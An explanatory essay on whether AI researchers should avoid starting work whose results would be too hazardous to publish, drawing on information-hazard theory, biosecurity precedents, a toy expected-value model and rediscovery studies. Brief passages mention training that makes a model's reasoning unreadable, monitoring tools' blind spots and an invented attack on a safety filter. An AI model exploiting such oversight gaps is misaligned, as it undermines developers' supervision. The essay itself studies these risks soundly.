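# Whether to start AI research whose results should not be published

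## What makes a research result one that should not be published?

Researchers normally publish what they find, but a few fields make exceptions. Nuclear physicists, computer-security specialists and biologists have long had to ask whether a finding would do more harm than good once anyone could read it. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now ask the same about some of their own work. Most of the debate is about whether a team should release a result it already has. But if a team can guess beforehand that it would not want to publish the result, it also has to decide whether to do the research at all.

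Vanessa Kosoy works on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. In *Needed* (2020), a short post on the online forum LessWrong, she wrote in passing that researchers should usually not begin work that belongs in the "should-not-be-published category". She added that the implications sometimes become clear only later, and that dangerous knowledge can still be net positive if it stays contained. Containment means keeping a result, or a model that embodies it, within a limited group for as long as it is dangerous.

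These additions narrow the advice considerably. Researchers can follow advice not to start only if they can tell in advance what their work will produce, and Kosoy grants that sometimes they cannot. Those who can tell may still have good reason to go ahead, if they can keep the result to themselves. How often the advice applies depends on how common these two cases are, and Kosoy gives no estimate. The advice is one of four considerations she listed for a future policy. She did not argue for it, and she closed by saying that she did not presume to have good answers.

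Kosoy was addressing a problem in her own field, AI alignment. Alignment researchers try to make AI safer, but they sometimes produce a capability advance, a result that makes AI systems more powerful or cheaper to build, whatever the researchers intended. Kosoy thought it unreasonable to expect each researcher to work out alone what to do with such a result, since the answer depends on how AI progresses as well as on technical knowledge. Organisations might have had internal policies, but as far as she knew they did not share or coordinate them. She asked for criteria, people to consult, and a plan for results that fail them. In the discussion that followed, she explained that she wanted guidelines for herself and other alignment researchers, and that she wanted to withhold results from the wider AI community more than from the general public.

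### Information hazards

The standard term, "information hazard", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines it as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. This definition is broad enough to include a train timetable that helps a pickpocket. Bostrom was cataloguing harms and deliberately did not weigh them against the benefits of knowledge, so his definition is not enough to decide what to publish. A narrower term is needed for that decision, so a hazardous result here means a research result whose open publication would be expected to do more harm than good. Kosoy wrote in her list that some results might bring powerful AI sooner and still be good to publish, because they improve the range of likely outcomes.

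Three of the information hazards in Bostrom's catalogue matter most for research, and a school exam can illustrate them. A photograph of the answer key is a data hazard, specific content that someone can use as it stands. The remark that this teacher always reuses old exams is an idea hazard. It contains no answers, but a motivated pupil can work out the rest. An attention hazard draws attention to information that is already public. Suppose the old exams have been on the school's website for years, among hundreds of other files, and the head teacher pins up a notice asking staff to stop mentioning that page. Every pupil who walks past the notice now knows where to look.

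Different kinds of information hazard call for different precautions. Deleting the details from a paper deals with a data hazard, where the details are dangerous, but not with an idea hazard, where the general idea is dangerous even without them. Bostrom points out that showing something is possible can by itself make others more likely to replicate it. A laboratory that announces a striking result but withholds the method has still told its rivals that there is something to find. An adversary who notices that an idea is being concealed may also conclude that it is valuable.

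### How an AI result can do harm

An AI result can be hazardous because it enables misuse, advances capabilities, or makes AI systems harder for people to oversee.

Misuse is the most familiar reason not to publish a result. In *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, Thilo Hagendorff (2019) gives synthetic video and text, personality analysis and the automated detection of software flaws as examples of work that others can easily use to cause harm. This kind of harm requires someone with bad intentions, and Hagendorff assumes that such people will always exist.

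A capability advance can cause harm even if no one intends it. Bostrom uses the term "development hazard" for cases where progress in a field increases what people can do, which may have bad consequences whether or not anyone is currently competing. For example, if a paper describes a training method that gets the same performance from half the computing power, every company that reads it can build a stronger model on the same budget. Kosoy worries about readers who are competent professionals doing an ordinary job.

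Research results can also weaken oversight of AI systems, an effect that is easier to miss. Developers supervise these systems partly by reading what they write while working through a problem, and partly by testing them before release. A training method that let a system reason with less compute but made its reasoning unreadable would weaken this supervision, even if the system became no more capable. Publishing a list of a monitoring tool's blind spots might also weaken supervision, though it would help people fix the tool. Such research is dual-use, meaning its results can be used for both good and harm.

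One commenter on Kosoy's post suggested grading such results by how far they go towards supplying something that very powerful AI still lacks, how practical they are, and how surprising they are. An unexpected working method would rank high, and an abstract synthesis of known ideas would rank low. The same commenter pointed out that applying this scheme requires a list of what is still missing, which may itself be an information hazard. Another commenter proposed publishing only work that has a better balance of safety progress to capability progress than research at large.

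### Why people sort the same result differently

Three researchers may agree on every technical fact about the method that halves the computing needed for training and still view its publication differently. One regards AI as an ordinary technology, sees cheaper tools for poorer universities, and publishes at once. Another worries that fraudsters and propagandists would get the cheaper tools too. The third fears that people will lose control of very capable AI systems, thinks the method would leave less time to prepare, and would rather not publish it.

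Only a small minority of AI researchers worry most about losing control of AI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a summer 2024 survey of 4,260 people who had published AI papers. In response to an open question about what single thing worried them most, 10.6% named malicious use, the most common answer. Alignment and control was named by 4.0%, and existential risk, the danger of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe, by 3%. Someone who worries most about misinformation may still take extinction seriously, the response rate was 7.6%, and views may have changed in the two years since the survey. Even so, the figures suggest that a randomly chosen reviewer would be more likely to object to a paper because it helps criminals than because it makes models more capable.

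Sharing Kosoy's concern about AI does not settle the matter either. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* covers about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all recruited through forum posts in 2024. (EA is effective altruism, a movement whose members took a parallel survey.) The alignment researchers generally disagreed that alignment research should not be done if it has some probability of advancing capabilities. They also wrongly expected their colleagues to see alignment and capabilities work as incompatible. This is weaker evidence against Kosoy's advice than it may look, because "some probability" covers nearly all alignment work, and a researcher can reject such a broad ban and still refuse to start the few projects that look worst.

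Jess Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, found three sorts of belief behind such disputes. The first concerns how the danger of misuse compares with the dangers of secrecy, such as handing control of AI to a few wealthy groups. The second is about whether holding back achieves anything when another group may develop and release the same technology. The third is about whether much more harmful systems will arrive soon, in which case the field might do well to build its procedures before it needs them. Some people also value openness for its own sake, but Whittlestone and Ovadya suspected that most disagreement comes down to these sorts of belief, which is mildly encouraging because evidence can bear on them.

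### The decisions before publication

Researchers have to decide whether to start a programme, whether to continue once results come in, whom to tell, and what to publish. An imagined project shows how deciding one of these questions does not decide the others.

A university team of four wants to build a detector for when a chatbot is guessing. In January the professor decides the project is worth doing and describes it in a grant application. In April a doctoral student finds that feeding the detector's signal back into training makes the chatbot markedly better at mathematics. The team talks it over and carries on, partly because she needs a thesis. In June she presents the finding to thirty people at a seminar. In August the colleague who wrote most of the code leaves for a job at an AI company. In October the team meets to decide whether to publish.

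By the October meeting, little is left to decide. The team can still choose not to publish the method, but thirty people know that it works, and a former member who could rebuild it now works for a firm that would profit from it. The people at the meeting would have had a real choice if the team had kept quiet about the finding in June. The professor could have avoided the dangerous finding altogether by choosing another project in January, but then the team would not have produced the detector either.

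Nonlinear, an incubator for projects concerned with the long-term future, distinguishes several options in its reading guide to information hazards. A team can develop the information and share it, develop it but not share it yet, share only part of it, share it with only some people, or avoid developing it. The team can also watch whether others are about to find the same thing.

A team can choose how to publish a result as well as whether to publish it. Whittlestone and Ovadya distinguish what a team releases, when, and to whom. In 2019, for example, OpenAI delayed the release of the full version of its language model GPT-2. Hagendorff orders what a team can release from the bare idea through pseudocode, a detailed paper and a trained model to a finished product. The earlier in this order a team stops, the more skill an outsider needs to reproduce the work.

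### Openness as the default

Scientists have good reasons to publish. Other people can check a published result for mistakes and build on it without repeating the work. Researchers also earn credit by publishing, which helps them get jobs and funding. One comment under Kosoy's post adds that openness helps with safety, because other researchers can warn a team that its work is dangerous or that it is neglecting a serious problem, which they can't do if the team keeps its work secret.

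AI researchers hold strongly to the norm of openness. As evidence, Whittlestone and Ovadya cite the backlash against *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a closed-access journal, and the growing number of top conferences that demand code and data along with papers. But few groups always release systems that others can run, and many leave out details needed for a straightforward replication, often for practical or commercial reasons.

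Bostrom thought that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to proceed as though it did not exist, because the benefits of information may far outweigh its costs. He also warned that policies to restrict information have often served special interests. Whittlestone and Ovadya had a similar concern that laboratories might cite misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves. The burden of justification therefore falls on whoever wants to withhold a result, and someone outside the team should be able to examine the reason. This is harder when the decision is not to start the research, because there is no paper for a trusted outsider to ask to read and very little else to inspect.

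Machine-learning researchers have at times been open to this kind of outside scrutiny. In a survey published in 2021, a strong majority of respondents thought that machine-learning institutions should review work for potential harms before publication. Those answers are now dated, since they predate ChatGPT. Respondents were also only supporting review, and an institution could review every paper and still publish them all.

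Two newer surveys cover related topics but do not show whether the 2021 majority still holds. The first report on the 2024 survey of AI researchers, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), includes divergent views about responsibility among its main findings, but nothing on pre-publication review. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) draws mainly on participants in ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, and concerns how public peer review should be.

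The imagined team would not have had a pre-publication review until October anyway. Whittlestone and Ovadya suggested assessing research at the start instead, much as ethics boards examine proposals for research on human subjects, so that a team could drop a risky direction or watch it more closely. They also recognized that this is difficult because much AI research develops very general capabilities, which people can put to many uses.

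## Why decide before the work starts and not when it is finished?

A team that waits until its research is finished will know much more about the result than it did at the start. But if the result is dangerous, the team can then only decide what to do with a secret it could have avoided having by not starting the work.

### What a secret result is worth

A team that expects a hazardous result and plans to keep it secret gives up most of the usual benefits of research, because outsiders can neither use the result nor check it. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes a case that shows how much checking can matter. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralize. They withheld its genetic sequence for fear of misuse, which also limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories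 obtained the bacteria, their tests contradicted the original findings about both the sequence and the antitoxins.

A secret project takes about as much staff time as a publishable one, and the team also has to guard the results.

A result may leak even if it is never published, and some results leak much more easily than others. Paul Scharre, a security analyst interviewed in Axios' *Computer science's public safety question*, thought that a harmful finding might justify suppression if it was difficult to discover but easy to reproduce. One researcher could reveal that kind of finding in a sentence of conversation, so a leak would not require stolen files.

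The team also cannot unlearn a result. Even if it deletes the code and destroys the notebooks, its members will still remember that the method worked and roughly how, and they will take that knowledge to their next jobs.

### Pressure to publish finished work

A team's promise to withhold its result if it turns out to be dangerous gets harder to keep as the work goes on, because the people who will judge the danger have more to lose by not publishing. In January, nobody on the imagined team with the guessing detector has much to lose by picking another topic. By October, the doctoral student has spent months on her finding and needs it for her thesis, and the professor has to show the funder something for the grant.

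Academic careers depend on publication. Lewis and colleagues observe that universities seldom grant tenure for papers that researchers withhold, and funders in the life sciences increasingly require researchers to make their data public. Funders also have policies on dual-use research, so not all incentives favor publication. According to Hagendorff, scientists who assess risks just before publication may downplay them in order to publish. Grant applicants also have a motive to downplay risks, but they have not yet spent money or years on the work.

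Once biology research has been submitted for publication, journals and reviewers hardly ever reject it on biosafety or biosecurity grounds, according to *COVID‐19 and the boundaries of open science and innovation*. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* reports that even when papers contain information that someone could use to make a virus more harmful or transmissible, editors have almost always published them in full. They usually asked for more detail about safety and security first. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* finds that editors and advisory bodies ultimately favoured publication in the best-known controversies, including the one over the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus.

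Many journals had not prepared for such a decision. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a survey of 400 life-science journals by David Resnik and colleagues at a US government health institute. Of the 155 that replied, 7.7% had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts. One editor had handled papers that turned out to be dual-use but had never heard the term.

None of this proves that editors gave in to pressure, since they may have judged correctly that the papers would do more good than harm. Editors also never see the worrying results that researchers drop, and Lewis and colleagues mention stories of scientists who threw out their virus stocks after a surprising finding. Another explanation is legal. Under a 1985 US directive, fundamental research was either open or classified, and *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* notes that classification was impractical for work already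 done in unclassified laboratories. This explanation supports deciding early, because those scientists could have arranged for secrecy only before they began.

Trying to impose secrecy late can also backfire. In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made a bird flu virus contagious in a mammal. A US advisory board later recommended against publishing his paper and a similar one, but the conference audience had already heard his main result. The dispute drew in the US and Dutch governments and the World Health Organization. Public disputes like this are attention hazards. Lewis and colleagues warn that they show bad actors which approaches experts consider most dangerous. The controversy led to new policies for vetting such research before anyone funds it.

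### The value of starting

A simple formula shows how these considerations fit together. Both the formula and the numbers are an illustration and come from no published source.

Let q be the chance that the result proves hazardous. A safe result gets published and brings a benefit B. A hazardous one stays contained and brings a smaller benefit b, but it leaks with probability L and then does harm H. The work costs c either way. The value of starting is

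(1 − q)B + q(b − LH) − c

and the value of not starting is zero.

Suppose B = 10, b = 2, L = 0.2, H = 100 and c = 1. A hazardous result is then worth 2 − 20 = −18 before subtracting c, because a one-in-five chance of losing 100 outweighs the benefit of 2. The formula simplifies to 9 − 28q, so starting is worthwhile only if q is below 9/28, or about 0.32. If the team is certain the result will be hazardous, starting is worth −19.

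With a leak chance of 0.01, the expected harm from a leak falls from 20 to 1. A project that is certain to produce a hazardous result then breaks even, and a project with any lower chance of producing one is worth starting. The table gives the values in between.

| Chance of a leak (L) | Starting pays if q is below | Value of starting if q = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.32 | −19 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | −9 |
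| 0.05 | 0.69 | −4 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0 |

This is why Kosoy's advice needs the word "usually". If leaks are likely and the team can do little with a secret result, it should avoid projects with even a moderate chance of producing a hazardous one. If the team can keep secrets, or badly needs the knowledge for its own work, it may be right to start a project whose result it knows it will never publish. For example, if the chance of a leak is 0.10 and keeping the result secret still brings a benefit of 12, a project certain to produce a hazardous result would be worth +1.

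The formula also shows what the team loses by waiting. Suppose it starts with q at 0.2, a reasonable bet with a value of 3.4, and the result turns out to be hazardous. The team has already spent the 1 that the work cost, and if it contains the result, it can expect −18. Publishing would be much worse, and destroying the files might make a leak less likely but would not rule it out. The team can no longer get the zero it would have had by not starting.

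So far the example has assumed that the team never publishes a result it should contain. Suppose instead that there is a 30% chance that it gives in and publishes a hazardous result, on top of the 20% chance of a leak. If these chances are independent, the result gets out with probability 1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 0.44. If publication is treated as equivalent to a leak, starting the work is then worthwhile only if q is below about 0.17. A team that doubts it would withhold a hazardous result should therefore be more selective about what it starts.

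Valuing not starting at zero is a simplification, because a team that turns down one project normally takes up another. If the alternative is worth 4, the risky project has to be worth more than 4, which lowers the limit on q from 0.32 to about 0.18 with the original numbers. Independent rediscovery, covered in the next section, weakens the case for not starting. If another group will soon find and release the same result, the first team prevents less harm by abstaining.

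The decision depends most on the harm H, which is also what people disagree about most. Someone who sees AI as an ordinary technology might put H at 10, in which case starting is worthwhile for any q below 0.9. Someone who thinks a leak could contribute to a catastrophe might put H at 1,000, in which case starting is worthwhile only if q is below about 0.04. For any q between those two limits, the first person would start the work and the second would not.

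### Who has argued for avoiding the research

The argument for avoiding hazardous research comes mostly from biology. Lewis and colleagues' first suggestion for managing hazardous information is to predict which work is likely to generate it. Where the risk is foreseeable, they think people make better decisions in advance than when the information already exists or the authors are about to publish it. They call for early thought about how to manage such work, which can mean doing it under tighter conditions or not doing it.

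Some biologists have argued that particular experiments should not have been done at all. In 2001 an Australian group that wanted to control mouse populations reported an altered mouse virus that killed vaccinated mice. Another group at the same institution thought their colleagues should not have attempted the work, because the outcome could have been predicted. Critics of the bird flu experiments also objected to the research and not only to its publication. Both objections came after the results, when it is easier to call the danger predictable.

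One participant in an online forum discussion of catastrophic biological risks endorsed a more general heuristic: avoid even coming up with ideas that are both novel and potentially dangerous. An idea counted as novel if it would be new to a fairly uninformed bad actor, so a danger that any expert could find in the literature might still count. The same person tried to choose research questions accordingly, which gives up less than abandoning the field would. For example, a biosecurity researcher can ask how outbreak detection is likely to improve without asking how someone might evade it.

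Hagendorff applies the term "forbidden knowledge" in machine learning to knowledge that people consider too sensitive, dangerous or taboo to produce or share. Most of his paper is about sharing, but he concedes that restrictions on publication would be unnecessary if researchers did not pursue directions that obviously lead to harm. He takes this idea from the philosopher Seumas Miller, who called it "collective scientific ignorance". Conferences and journals would also have to avoid inviting papers on such topics.

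Hagendorff would consider applying the idea only to very specific kinds of applied work, such as some research on synthetic media, and he has doubts even about those. He opposes any attempt to restrict foundational research because machine learning is mostly a general-purpose technology. His limits exclude much of what worries Kosoy, since work on more efficient training is foundational research.

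Computer scientists have mostly argued about what to do with finished papers. Axios reported that Brent Hecht, a researcher, and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, disagreed about potentially harmful work. Hecht wanted authors to publish it with a discussion of how to mitigate the harm. Clark would have withheld it in rare cases, though he accepted that this would slow research. Recent guidance in biology has much the same focus on finished work. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), from the research organisation RAND, says that institutions still lack clear guidance on hazardous information, and offers them a procedure for making decisions about disclosure.

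### Deciding on little information

The obvious objection to screening at the start is that the team knows least about its result then. A commenter on Kosoy's post argued that a policy made in advance requires a good classification of possible results, and that novel insights are almost by definition unexpected. Lewis and colleagues agree that in many cases nobody could have predicted the hazard. Even when people know what to look for, they still have to weigh the risks against the benefits. In *Biosecurity Policy in the US*, Lev and Samimian-Darash (2014) call this assessment probably the most complicated part of the US government's 2012 policy on research of this kind, and say they were surprised at how little attention it had received.

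With bad information, teams will sometimes start hazardous work and sometimes turn down harmless work. Take ten projects that each have a 40% chance of a hazardous result, with the original numbers. The formula gives each a value of −2.2, so the teams should start none of them. On average, six of the ten would have been safe and worth 9 each after costs. By turning down all ten, the teams give up 54 to avoid a loss of 76. That is worthwhile on these numbers, but 54 is still a large loss, and nobody will ever know which projects were safe. The value given up could also be much larger than it appears at the time. In the 1960s, biologists studying how bacteria cut up foreign DNA had little reason to expect that the enzymes involved would become basic tools of biotechnology.

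Lewis and colleagues think uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating a danger tends to do more harm than overestimating it. Suppose a team's best guess for H is 20, but it sees one chance in ten that the true figure is 820. The formula should use the average, which is 100. If the team used its best guess instead, it would set its limit on q at 0.75 when it should be 0.32. The team does need some reason for the 820, because an imaginative critic can attach a small chance of disaster to almost any project.

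Lewis and colleagues add that information which clarifies the hazard is very valuable. A team can therefore start with a small study designed to show what kind of result the full project would produce. Suppose this pilot subtracts 0.2 from a project's value and flags 80% of hazardous projects and 20% of safe ones. The team continues only if the pilot doesn't flag the project. Of a hundred projects with a 40% chance of a hazardous result, 48 safe ones and 8 hazardous ones would continue. The average value per project, after subtracting the 0.2, rises from −2.2 to +2.6, so even an unreliable pilot can make it worth exploring a project that the team should otherwise refuse.

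Kosoy suggests testing new algorithms with limited computing power, or only on certain kinds of data or environments. She expects several tiers of precaution, matched to an algorithm's estimated potential. She was thinking of tests on algorithms that already exist, but a team could use the same limits in such a pilot while deciding whether to develop an algorithm further.

A pilot helps only if the team can recognise the danger without creating it, which may be harder in AI than elsewhere. The commenter who doubted advance policies compared AI with nuclear weapons, where the basic theory is fairly simple and the hard part is building the hardware. In AI, the commenter thought, the hard part is knowing what to do. If so, a pilot lasting a few weeks could produce the very insight the team hoped to avoid, and the risk of a leak would begin then. Pilots are safer when the idea is already well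 known and the open question is how well it works at scale.

An even easier check could be added to preregistration, the practice in several fields of filing a dated plan before a study begins. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* proposes that the platforms that host these plans ask researchers to consider how others might misuse the work. Preregistered plans are generally public, however, so the plan for a dangerous project would have to be kept confidential.

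Funders can also screen for risk when researchers apply for grants. According to *Why has Not There Been More Research of Concern?*, three large British funders of medical and biological research adopted review procedures for risky applications in 2005. The article criticizes the lack of public explanation in this period of how such assessments were or could be done, so two decades of reviews may provide less evidence than they should on whether early screening works.

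### Freedom of inquiry

Another objection is that freedom of inquiry has value apart from what any project produces. This objection would remain even if everyone could predict results perfectly. People want to understand the world, and they have good reason to distrust authorities who decide what others may find out. Germany protects freedom of research in its constitution. Hagendorff calls restrictions even on narrow applied research problematic because they undermine scientific freedom.

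In *Two Millian Arguments*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that freedom of inquiry has limits, drawing on the liberal tradition that its defenders usually invoke. John Stuart Mill valued free expression because he valued people's freedom to shape their own lives. Some research may reach conclusions that threaten this more basic freedom for certain people, for example by reviving the belief that a disadvantaged group is naturally inferior. Kitcher thought Mill's principle counts against unrestricted inquiry in those cases.

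*Two Millian Arguments* replies by drawing on another philosopher, Helen Longino, who treats free critical discussion as the foundation of knowledge. If the trouble is that people accept harmful conclusions too readily, better criticism could address it without restricting research. This works reasonably well for Kitcher's cases, where the harmful conclusion may be mistaken or poorly supported. It helps much less with a hazardous AI result. If a training method really halves the cost of building a powerful system, it will still work however thoroughly critics examine it, and their criticism may even improve it.

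How strong the objection is depends on who makes the decision. Laws against a type of research are hard to write and harder to enforce. After the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep, several American states considered bills against human cloning whose wording appeared to cover identical twins. Scientists who dislike a ban can also move to a country without one. Kosoy meant her policy to be entirely voluntary, although she thought that people who pledged to follow it might earn more trust and be told about some unpublished work. A researcher who decides against a project on these grounds is using her freedom of inquiry, which has always included choosing what to work on.

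Most decisions about what to research involve some pressure from others. A supervisor can steer a student away from a topic, and a company can cancel a project, often without saying why. Funders reject most proposals, and nobody has a right to a particular grant. But if every funder in a field applied the same test, a researcher who failed it could not get a grant from any of them, so a voluntary norm would work much like a ban.

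## Does it help to abstain if someone else will find it anyway?

Even a test that every funder applied would not cover AI companies, which pay for their own research, or laboratories in countries where those funders have no say. If one of these will soon find the same result, a careful team prevents very little harm by abstaining. Abstaining may even make things worse, because the team gives up a head start it could have used to build a defence.

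The objection is correct that abstaining seldom prevents a discovery forever. A team can usually hope only to delay it. The length of that delay is the decision's counterfactual effect, meaning the difference it makes compared with what would have happened anyway. It depends on how long independent rediscovery would take, where others find the same result without any leak from the first team.

### What a delay is worth

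Suppose a team could discover an attack on a widely used safety filter. Another group will find and publish the same attack in 12 months, and a fix takes 18 months to build. These numbers are invented, like the others in this section's examples.

| The team's choice | Attack becomes public | Fix is ready | Months of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the work and publish now | Month 0 | Month 18 | 18 |
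| Do not start | Month 12 | Month 30 | 18 |
| Do the work in secret and start on the fix | Month 12 | Month 18 | 6 |

Abstaining delays the exposure by a year but does not shorten it. Working in secret shortens it by two thirds, if the team can keep the secret and still tell the people who have to build the fix. If the attack leaked in month 3, the exposure would last 15 months and begin nine months sooner than if the team had never started.

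This case for a head start applies only when the research reveals a problem that people can fix, which a training method that halves the cost of a powerful model does not. People can prepare for more capable models by improving oversight or passing laws, but they can do most of that without knowing the method, so delaying its discovery by a year gives them roughly another year to prepare.

Delaying one discovery can also delay the ones after it. A commenter in the forum discussion *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* imagined a field whose important discoveries have to come in order, one a year. Someone who makes the 2025 discovery in 2024 also brings every later discovery forward by a year. The commenter was counting benefits, but the same would be true of harms.

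The objection applies to the benefits of the research as well as the harms. If another group will publish in a few months, the world gains little from the first team's good results. In the earlier illustration, starting was worth 9 − 28q after subtracting 1 for the work itself, where q is the chance of a hazardous result. If rivals are so close that the team adds only a tenth of each benefit and harm, the value becomes −2.8q. The expected harm is much smaller, but even a project that is certain to be safe only breaks even.

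So a team that really believes others are about to find a result usually has a reason to work on something else. The exception is when finding it first would give the team a head start on defence, which is most useful when rivals are close behind. If early knowledge let the team build a defence worth 5, the value of starting would be +2q.

### How often scientists rediscover things

Sociologists have collected cases of independent discovery for more than a century. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150. The blog (Roughly) Daily (2025) reports that the sociologist Robert Merton later found 261. One of the blog's examples is the jet engine, which Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle invented separately in the 1930s.

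Merton (1961), in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, called such cases multiples and proposed that all discoveries are in principle multiples, including those that seem to have had only one discoverer. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog post about his work, gives the example of Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death until other scientists made them again. The historian John Hedley Brooke recounts another of Merton's arguments, that scientists worry a great deal about being first, which suggests that a sole discoverer has often just beaten others to the discovery.

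Merton thought that almost any result will turn up eventually, but in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) he warned that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that nobody has properly identified. Historians know who made a discovery, but usually not how many others worked on the problem and failed. If few enough people work on a problem, he wrote, the discovery may stop being inevitable for a while. He was warning funders who wanted to avoid duplicated effort, but the same point is encouraging for researchers who want to delay something dangerous, since every team that abstains leaves fewer people looking.

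Merton also thought that a scientific genius does the work of many less talented scientists. An exceptional researcher who abstains may therefore delay a discovery longer than an average one would.

Famous cases of rediscovery don't show how often it happens. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, reviews attempts to measure the rate. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that somebody had already beaten them to the result of their current project. If they were halfway through on average, about 2.5% of projects are beaten to their result before they end. Structural biologists deposit almost every protein model in a shared databank, usually before publication, so researchers can see when two teams have worked on the same protein. This happened for 2.9% of proteins. Disputes over who invented something first affected only about 0.02% of successful US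 patent applications.

Clancy then asked what would happen if a researcher dropped an idea. If the chance that someone else publishes it is 2–3% a year, the chance that nobody has published it after 20 years is 54–67%. If the chance is instead 2–3% per two-year project, the 20-year figure rises to 74–82%. On these figures, abstaining would often delay a result by decades.

Clancy takes periods when science split into groups that could not easily read each other's work as further evidence that discoveries can go unmade for a long time. After the First World War broke out, the share of citations going to papers from the enemy side fell by 85%, and the two sides' research topics diverged. During the Cold War, a Harvard mathematician was stuck on one problem for 20 years and asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. He finally asked a Soviet mathematician, whose colleagues had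 worked extensively on such problems.

These rates are averages over ordinary projects, but Clancy says rediscovery is relatively common for ideas people know will be big. For hazardous AI results, that may matter more than the averages. Every AI company would like to train its models for half the price, so a method for doing this is much more likely to have several discoverers than a typical protein structure is.

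### Discoveries with no close rival

Claude Shannon's information theory, a mathematical account of how much information a channel can carry, may have been a discovery that nobody else was about to make. The opening post of *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* argues that the closest earlier work was 20 years old and had none of the core ideas.

A commenter replied that such claims are hard to check. Any rivals Shannon had might have dropped their work when he published. Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity went unnoticed for decades until several scientists rediscovered them, which suggests that he was far ahead but also that his work may have made little difference. The commenter would be more convinced by a lost proof that others found 40 years later and immediately hailed as a major advance.

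Even so, Shannon's case looks different from that of the transistor, which his colleagues at Bell Labs invented. The transistor's inventors worried that a university laboratory would beat them to a patent. Several groups knew what they wanted to build and were trying to build it. Shannon had no such competition, because most engineers assumed that different kinds of message needed different kinds of channel and saw no problem to solve.

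To estimate how soon someone else might get the same result, a team can ask whether other people already recognise the problem and how long the ingredients for solving it have been available. If a new tool made the work possible last year, rivals are probably close, but if the ingredients have been available for a long time, they may go unused for a good while longer. Microscopes, for example, existed for two centuries before Louis Pasteur combined observations, theory and experiments into a convincing case that germs cause disease.

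Many discoveries fall somewhere in between. For example, cryptographers outside IBM and the US government took more than a decade to rediscover differential cryptanalysis, a method of attacking ciphers.

### How quickly AI developers match a withheld method

Conditions in AI companies favour quick rediscovery, since many well-funded teams want the same improvements and use similar tools. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a language model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI said that it had used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, and that o1 improved when it had longer to think, but it did not publish the full method. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 and published a paper describing how it had trained the model. DeepSeek reported that R1 performed about as well as o1 on tests of mathematics and programming.

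DeepSeek took about four months to match o1 and publish a method. But OpenAI had already announced that the approach worked and named its main ingredient, so this isn't clear evidence of independent rediscovery. DeepSeek may already have been working on the same approach, but nobody outside the company can say how long it would have needed if OpenAI had kept quiet or had never done the work.

The withheld version of GPT-2 is even weaker evidence of rediscovery. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes how two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that malicious actors could do the same. OpenAI had withheld the trained model but not the basic method, so the students were copying a known design.

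Another possible measure is the performance gap between closed models and open ones, which anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates how many months the best open models lag behind. This lag can be shorter or longer than the time it takes to rediscover a secret method. It can be shorter because a closed company may have used its method privately for months before releasing a model, and because an open developer can catch up by using a different method, buying more computing power or training on a closed model's answers. It can be longer because an open developer may know the method for a year before it can afford to use it.

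If rivals are only a short time behind, withholding a method will not keep them from similar performance for long. This is a serious problem for anyone hoping to delay a danger that comes from what the models can do. But when the danger comes from the method itself, for example because it makes a model's reasoning unreadable, rivals who catch up in some other way may never create it.

### Who would find it, and who could use it

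The harm from a rediscovery depends on who makes it. Shevlane and Dafoe offer a framework for judging whether publishing research does more to help people misuse it or to help people defend against misuse. Their framework is about publication, but a team can ask the same questions before starting a project.

Shevlane and Dafoe first ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another. They warn against thinking only of the most capable attackers. A government that spreads disinformation may employ researchers who could produce the result, but most fraudsters could not produce it.

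Some attackers never read research papers, and others lack the money or skill to use what they read. A paper that contains everything needed for an attack is more dangerous than one that leaves years of work to do. Defensive research can help attackers too, because someone who understands how a detector works may be able to evade it.

The people who gain most from a publication are able to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the Goldilocks zone. Its limits depend on what the team releases. A deep insight can help even experts, because they might never have had it. Code mostly helps people with less skill, because experts could write it themselves from a good paper. A trained model is particularly useful to people who cannot pay for the training.

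Shevlane and Dafoe also ask which defenders would have had the knowledge anyway and which can use it. A warning helps little if there is one obvious way to misuse a technology and everybody already knows it. They then ask how many more people would work on a solution after publication, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it would be to get it to everyone who needs it. In 2003, for instance, a researcher published a weakness in the kind of lock that lets one master key open every door in a building. The only complete remedy he knew of was to replace the master-key system, building by building.

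Some knowledge hardly helps defenders. The design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium brings a country closer to building a nuclear bomb, but it does not help a neighbouring country build a better bunker.

### Why software flaws are a poor guide to AI

Many of the arguments in the debate about publishing AI research come from computer security, where researchers usually disclose a flaw after warning the company that can fix it. Shevlane and Dafoe think disclosure often makes sense for software. Attackers may well find the flaw themselves, since software has a constant supply of flaws and finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically.

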